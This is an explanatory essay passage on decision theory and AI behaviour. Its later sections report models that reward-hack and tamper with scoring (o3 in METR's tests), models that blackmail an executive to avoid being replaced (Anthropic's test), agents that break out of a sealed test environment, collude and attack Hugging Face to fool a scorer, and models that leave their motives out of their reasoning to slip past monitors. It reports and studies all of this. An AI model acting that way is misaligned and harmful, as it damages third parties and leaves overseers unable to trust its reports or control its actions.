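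The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box, or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would leave the open one. Causal decision theory says to take both, because the agent's choice can't change what is already in the box. Functional decision theory compares

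Take only the closed box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Take both: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

and takes only the closed box. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, they give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other.

Now suppose the AI's rival decided whether to attack by accurately modelling how the AI makes decisions. After the attack, an AI that followed functional decision theory would still take into account that rivals who modelled it would attack half the time if its procedure was to leave the city alone, but only 1% of the time if its procedure was to retaliate. It would therefore retaliate, although it knew that this attack had already happened and that wrecking the city would repair nothing.

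Yudkowsky and Soares stress that their theory still maximizes expected utility and differs from causal decision theory only in how an agent works out what would happen if it chose differently. By its own calculation, the AI gains 48.95 by being an agent that retaliates. The harm is therefore strictly pointless if the AI calculates expected utility only from what retaliation can still cause, but not if it also counts the attacks that its way of deciding prevents.

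The computer scientist Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains that an updateless agent picks its policy before taking account of what it has observed. If the policy is to retaliate after an attack, the agent doesn't reconsider when it learns that an attack has happened.

Supporters of functional decision theory hope that it will protect agents against blackmail. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has a program that will publish information damaging to both her and her victim, at a cost of $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. The blackmailer predicts her victims perfectly and starts the program only if she expects payment. A victim who follows causal decision theory would pay, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, so the blackmailer starts the program.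 A victim who follows functional decision theory would refuse, so the blackmailer leaves her alone.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a similar case, involving a computer virus, in which an agent that follows causal decision theory pays, even though a designer who follows the same theory would build an agent that refuses. An AI that followed causal decision theory and could rewrite itself might therefore adopt a different rule.

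### Schwarz and MacAskill

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who criticized functional decision theory in 2018, agrees that people who would refuse to pay blackmailers are less likely to face blackmail. But he denies that someone who is already being blackmailed, and would lose less by paying, should therefore refuse. He also imagines a man deciding whether to have a child, knowing that a child would make him miserable. The man's father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably never have existed, so under the theory he should have a child, even though his decision can't affect his own birth.

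The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) gives a starker case. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one. She made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent learns from a note that there is a bomb in the left-hand box. Functional decision theory still requires the agent to take that box and burn to death.

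Defenders reply that an agent who always takes the left-hand box has only a 10⁻²⁴ chance of being killed by a bomb, whereas always taking the right-hand box costs $100. On average, the first policy is better unless her life is worth more than $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that the agent in his story can see the bomb and could save her life for $100, so she isn't choosing between average results.

Critics also say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what an agent will choose, not to how she reasons, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. This seems a fair answer to the charge that the problem is rigged, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do once the prediction can no longer help her, which is largely what Lewis and the early Gauthier disagreed about. Even if the critics are right that the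 retaliating AI is irrational, it could still attack the city.

It is also hard to tell which events depend on an agent's decision procedure in the required way. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical system is computing. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that inferring these dependencies from observation is perhaps their theory's largest open problem. A rival who relied on rumours about AIs in general might not have modelled this AI's reasoning at all, and the AI would then have much less reason to retaliate.

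### When a policy of retaliation doesn't pay

The policy helps only if the rival knows about it before deciding whether to attack. If the AI keeps the policy secret, the chance of attack stays at 50% and the expected loss rises from 50 to 52.5. A convincing bluff would do slightly better than a real policy, with an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1. It would prevent just as many attacks, and the AI wouldn't lose another 5 carrying out the threat when deterrence failed. Kavka thinks bluffing will generally be promising, and therefore that few real situations fit his paradoxes. An AI whose code its rivals could read would find bluffing much harder.

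Some attackers ignore threats. They may be too angry to care, or may have launched an automatic weapon before they learned of the policy. They may also have their own policy of resisting threats. Gauthier suggests that fully rational people might adopt such a policy, in which case it might never be rational for them to threaten each other.

The AI could also be wrong about how well the threat works. Retaliating is the better policy only if the threat reduces the chance of attack from 50% to below about 47.6% (50 divided by 105). If the true figure is 49%, the AI loses more on average than it would with no threat, and it wrecks the city in almost half of all cases. A visible threat might even provoke an attack, because people who learn that an AI is prepared to destroy a city may try to disable it first. An AI that forecast this accurately would not adopt the policy.

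Retaliation sometimes serves a purpose. If wrecking the city reduced the chance of another attack of the same size by more than five percentage points, it would save the AI more, on average, than the 5 the AI lost by doing it. An AI that chose single acts would then retaliate too. Lewis similarly points out that people who stake their reputation on a threat have something to gain by carrying it out. He also says that uncertainty about what might happen can be enough to deter an enemy. He thought the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence that the United States actually practised.

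### Commitment races

If each side can gain by committing before the other, both have a reason to hurry. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw away the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes this danger in *The Commitment Races problem*, an online essay about agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they make threats whenever they expect them to work and give in to credible threats.

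Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think about bullying and then rewrite themselves to punish it severely, but they define bullying slightly differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

Suppose two AIs have to divide 100 units of energy. Each values every unit it can use equally, but the first can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of the most it could use, so the first gets about 33 and the second about 67. The first AI insists on 50 and the second asks for 67, and each regards the other's demand as bullying. Because each has bound itself to punish the other, they end up in an all-out war that neither wanted.

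One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit from thinking longer, but each has an incentive to commit before it has done so. Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but he argues that a person can't become permanently vengeful at will, whereas an AI might do so by altering its code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, a threat that would have been much more serious if she had been able to bind herself to it.

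Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligence could refuse to simulate the other side until it had made its own commitment, and so avoid being influenced. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from leading to disaster. A waiting period before commitments become binding could let each side see what the others have chosen and withdraw, but it could also start new races over what to do when the period ends.

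### Surrogate goals

Some researchers have looked for ways to make failed threats less destructive. In 2018 Tobias Baumann, who studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale, proposed giving an AI a *surrogate goal*, which is to prevent something harmless as if it were a serious loss. His example is preventing the creation of a platinum sphere of a particular size.

Suppose a blackmailer could threaten to destroy an AI's factory, which would be a loss of 100 to the AI. If the designers make the AI count the creation of a platinum sphere as a loss of 100 too, the blackmailer can threaten to make a sphere instead. If the AI refuses to pay and the blackmailer carries out that threat, the blackmailer makes a sphere and the factory is still standing.

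The AI has to respond to threats to make spheres just as it would to threats to destroy the factory. If it gave in more easily, it would attract more blackmail, and if it gave in less easily, blackmailers would go back to threatening the factory. Blackmailers also have to believe that the AI has the surrogate goal, and making a sphere must not be much harder for them than destroying the factory.

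The surrogate goal would protect the city from the retaliating AI only if the rival held it, because the rival is the one the AI is trying to deter. People can't simply decide to fear a platinum sphere as much as the destruction of their city, but they could let another AI decide for them whether to attack, and design it to treat the two as equally bad. The retaliating AI could then deter an attack by threatening to make a sphere, if it trusted the other AI to stay in charge and adopted this milder policy before any attack.

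## Do trained AI systems do things they themselves describe as wrong or useless?

Each AI in the examples so far had an explicit utility function and a rule for using it, but a language model has neither. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well, and then adjust them further so that its answers and actions earn high scores. The finished model doesn't look up a score before it acts. Its weights usually stay fixed while people use it, but its goal can change with each new instruction. A fixed utility function may therefore not describe these systems. If it doesn't, the proof that a maximizer won't knowingly do strictly pointless harm, except in a tie, doesn't apply to them.

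### Do language models have consistent preferences?

A model without a written utility function could still choose as if it had one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two of these at a time, in both orders, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They then counted how often it chose each one.

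They then tried to fit the answers to a single scale on which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. On this scale, the probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² measures how much that utility varies. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's average utility is one unit higher than y's and their σ² values add up to 1, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The better the values of μ and σ² reproduce the model's answers, the more its preferences resemble a utility function.

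Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. The largest models produced them less than 1% of the time. Larger models were also more decisive. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense", and report cases in which a model valued itself above humans.

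Other researchers doubt that such answers reveal anything stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the preferences leading models express can change considerably with the format of the question. Requiring an answer of "A" or "B" also makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent between two outcomes, because it picks each one half the time when researchers ask the question in both orders.

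Large models' preferences rarely formed cycles, so the models are unlikely to be answering at random. But the experiment relied mainly on what models say they prefer, and a model could rank 500 sentences consistently without using that ranking when it acts.

### Acting on a stored value

Some learning systems do store a number for how good each action is, and this can lead them to act against a correct forecast. A simple version of the learning rule is

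V ← V + α × (r − V)

V is the stored estimate for an action, r is the reward the system has just received for taking it, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. After each trial, the estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards the latest reward.

Suppose a factory AI has often earned a reward of 10 by diverting a farm's water to cool a machine. Engineers then remove the machine. The AI's world model correctly predicts that diverting the water will now earn 0 and leaving it alone will earn 1. By the AI's own forecast, the gain from the harm is 0 − 1 = −1, so the harm is strictly pointless. But if the AI picks the action with the highest value stored from past rewards, it compares 10 with 1 and diverts the water.

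With a learning rate of 0.1, each useless diversion removes a tenth of the estimate. It falls to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29, and after ten trials it is

10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5

The AI therefore keeps diverting the water. The estimate drops below 1 only after 22 diversions, and with a learning rate of 0.01 it would take 230. The forecast was right from the first day but didn't influence the choice.

Reinforcement learning researchers call a system that acts on stored values "model-free" and one that plans with forecasts "model-based". Acting on stored values is faster, because looking up a number takes less computation than working out the consequences of every action. An AI could combine the two, as in Dyna, a design the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in the early 1990s. Dyna uses a model of the world to simulate actions and updates the stored values from the simulated results. With this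 design, the factory AI could correct its estimate without taking any more of the farm's water.

Psychologists had already tested whether animals act on stored values. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. They then made one of the foods repellent by letting the rats eat it and then injecting them with a drug that causes nausea. For some rats this was the food they had earned with the lever, and for others it was the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but delivered no food, so the rats couldn't learn anything new about the lever by earning the food and finding it disgusting.

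The rats that had learned to dislike the lever's food pressed less than the others. A rat that acted only on a stored value for pressing would have pressed as often as before, since nothing had happened at the lever to change that value. These rats seem to have combined their knowledge that the lever produced that food with their new dislike of it.

In a 1982 follow-up by Adams, rats that had earned food with 100 presses before the sickness still pressed less afterwards, but making the food repellent had no clear effect on rats that had earned it with 500. They kept working for food they would no longer eat. Psychologists usually describe this as a habit. It may be the closest laboratory counterpart to the factory AI, although an experimenter can only infer what a rat expects. Long training also doesn't always have this effect. De Wit and colleagues (2018) tried to produce such habits in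 people in five experiments and failed each time.

It isn't clear that language models store values in this way. Some training methods do learn value estimates, but they use them to adjust the model's weights, and the finished model doesn't use them when it acts. A similar problem could still arise if training has made a model more likely to act in a certain way. Once its weights stop changing, α in the learning rule is zero, so the tendency won't fade however often the action turns out to be useless. Only something in the text the model is reading could lead it to behave differently.

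### Calculating the right move and making another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured how often a language model acts on its own correct reasoning. They tested Gemma2, a family of fairly small Google models, on a game in which the player presses coloured buttons that pay out random amounts. An untried button might pay more than the best one found so far. A standard method called UCB deals with this by scoring each button on its average payout plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has tried less often.

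The researchers told the largest model, with 27 billion weights, to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and then press a button accordingly. It played 64 games of 50 rounds. In 87% of rounds its reasoning correctly identified the button with the highest score. Even when the reasoning was correct, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for this last figure.)

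The smallest model had the cruder fault of repeating any button that appeared many times in its record of the game. It did this in up to 96% of cases, even when the payout was poor, while the largest model did it only 14% of the time. Further training on rewards from the game made the smallest model do this less often but didn't stop it.

These results show that a model can calculate correctly in its written reasoning and then not act on the result. They are weaker evidence that the model acted against its own judgement. The researchers had told it which method to use, so it may have calculated the UCB scores without treating them as a reason to press anything. When they arranged for every button to be tried at the start, the largest model played almost as well as UCB, so its main problem was that it explored too little. Nobody was harmed in these games, and Schmied and colleagues say the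 question needs research on the most capable models.

### Cheating that a model disavows

More capable models sometimes cheat at a task and then agree that nobody wanted them to. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes many examples from METR's tests of AI capabilities. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score without doing the task as its designers intended. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program, o3 interfered with the speed measurement and submitted the answer that the scoring system had already computed.

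The testers showed o3 its plan and asked ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. o3 answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, it reliably said that its cheating was in line with what the user wanted.

METR then tried adding instructions to one of the tasks, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the problem as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the instructions said that the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, it planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. Human experts who attempted METR's tasks could earn more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

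Across one large set of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on another set, where o3 could often read the whole scoring program, and on one task it eventually cheated in every run.

o3 knew what the user wanted but wasn't motivated by it, as Bensinger's slogan would suggest. This doesn't mean that o3 considered the cheating pointless, because a fake program that is worthless to the user can still earn a high score. METR points out that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high reward, including cheating. o3 earned no reward from METR's tests, so it had probably learned to cheat in training and kept doing it, much as a rat might keep pressing a lever that no longer delivers food.

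METR also considers a more innocent explanation, that a model might see the tests as a game in which finding an unusual solution is part of the challenge. The version about helping scientists was meant to rule this out, but METR admits that it was still rather contrived, and o3 might have behaved differently if it had believed the stakes were real. The answer "no" might also be weak evidence of the model's motives. A model trained to be a helpful assistant has learned how such an assistant describes cheating, and could give that description whatever its reason for cheating.

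### Naming the objection and going on

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether 16 models from several companies would deliberately harm people when given control of an email account at a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, the model reads emails showing that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

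Many of the models noted in their reasoning that the action was unethical, then took it anyway. One described blackmail as risky and unethical, but thought it might be the most effective way to avoid being wiped. So the models described the harm as wrong but not useless, and chose blackmail because they expected it to work. Explicit instructions against such actions made them less common but did not prevent them entirely.

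The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The emails also placed the threat and the secret close together. Language models learn from many stories, and a secret like this usually matters later in a story, so the model may have been continuing the plot that the emails suggested. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility.

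Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was probably in a test. This counts against the idea that models misbehave only because they treat the situation as a test with nothing at stake. It doesn't rule it out, because the researchers didn't control which runs aroused suspicion, and a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

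### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents did real harm while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether an AI can exploit known security flaws. Each agent was a copy of a model and was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They broke into its internal systems and took private information.

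In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined roughly 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote, including their private reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on its public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents soon worked out the secret answers by illegitimate means. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating, so they looked for a way to deceive it. They hoped to find information about how the scorer worked in Hugging Face's systems.

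Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
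| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These reasons are mostly instrumental, and none is a wish to damage Hugging Face. The agents often changed what they were doing when a plan stopped looking useful. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its own task, though it thought this unlikely. It assigned other agents to look for a connection and seems to have lost interest when they found nothing. Another agent considered an extra attempt to tamper with its scoring. It gave up the idea because it estimated that the attempt would help in fewer than 5% of cases and that the risk of ruining its own task was perhaps above 20%.

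Several agents ended their runs early, or took steps that would make them fail, because this might produce information for the others. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero," and concluded that the sacrifice was rational. Harming itself this way makes sense if the agent cared about the group as well as its own score, but would seem pointless to an observer who assumed it cared only about its score.

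The attack was unnecessary, but the agents didn't know that. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read the agents' records. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have gotten a perfect score just by submitting the answers they already had. They harmed a company because of a mistaken forecast. This is a serious kind of accident, but the assumption of accurate forecasts excludes it.

In their August investigation, Wijk and colleagues found many agents writing that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and none concluding that it was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". These findings contradict the suggestion in Fortune (2026) in July that the models may not have considered the attack cheating. They do support the description of the agents' motives by a Hugging Face employee quoted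 in the same article, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

In rare cases, the agents' objections changed what they did. One agent called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to shut down any of Hugging Face's machines, because of the ethical risk. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to his data, and dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it as manipulative. A handful of agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

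OpenAI traces much of this to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and exploring systems without permission both became more common over the training runs that led to the research model. It also found that agents were more likely to join the message exchange when they could work for longer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

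The same models could behave very differently in another setting. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and software of its public products, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary experiments. This seems to conflict with METR's finding that instructions barely affected o3, but the models were different, and METR had added only a sentence or so to a task on which o3 was already very likely to cheat. If a change of setting can have so large an effect, a single fixed utility function for outcomes such as "Hugging Face suffers a break-in" describes the model poorly. A utility function that varied with the instructions could fit the results, but it would predict very little about a new setting.

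Role-play is a less convincing explanation here than in Anthropic's experiment, because nobody had written a story for the agents and Hugging Face was a real company. The agents did know they were being evaluated, and a hacking test may well encourage a model to treat hacking as acceptable. But one agent wrote that the user had authorized an attack only on the target server, not on Hugging Face, so it evidently understood the limits of the exercise.

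The investigators had six days and far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often made mistakes and uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Their finding that agents knew they were out of bounds came from a sample of only 10 to 30 records. The quotations from the agents are strong evidence that some recognized the problem, but they don't show how many did.

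### How far to trust stated reasoning

All this evidence depends on what the models wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect the cause of its behaviour. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions and checking whether the models' written reasoning mentioned them. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

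Tests with simple hints may make written reasoning look less revealing than it is, because a model can follow a simple hint without thinking. METR (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a hint, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect this. A long attack on a company's systems takes a lot of reasoning, so the agents' notes are probably a fairly good guide to their plans. OpenAI also reports that the models wrote openly about trying to deceive the automatic scorer.

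The agents could hardly have carried out the attack without working through its steps, but they could have done so without writing that it was unethical. That remark might express a real consideration that was outweighed by a stronger one, or it might equally be a phrase the model produces because people often write such things before doing something questionable. To tell the difference, researchers could delete or reverse the remark partway through a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and compare what it does over many runs with and without the change. If the remark never affected the action, it would be a mistake to say that the model had overridden a moral objection.

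This also complicates the idea of an AI in which one part judges the harm and another part selects the action. In a language model, the same network generates the judgement and then the action, and the judgement can be part of its input when it generates the action. The link between the two can be weak, as it was for Gemma2 and the buttons, but the model has no separate judging part that engineers could put in charge.

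Developers could also damage the evidence by accident. METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and perhaps to leave its motives out of its reasoning. The model might then stop describing its conduct as wrong without behaving any better.
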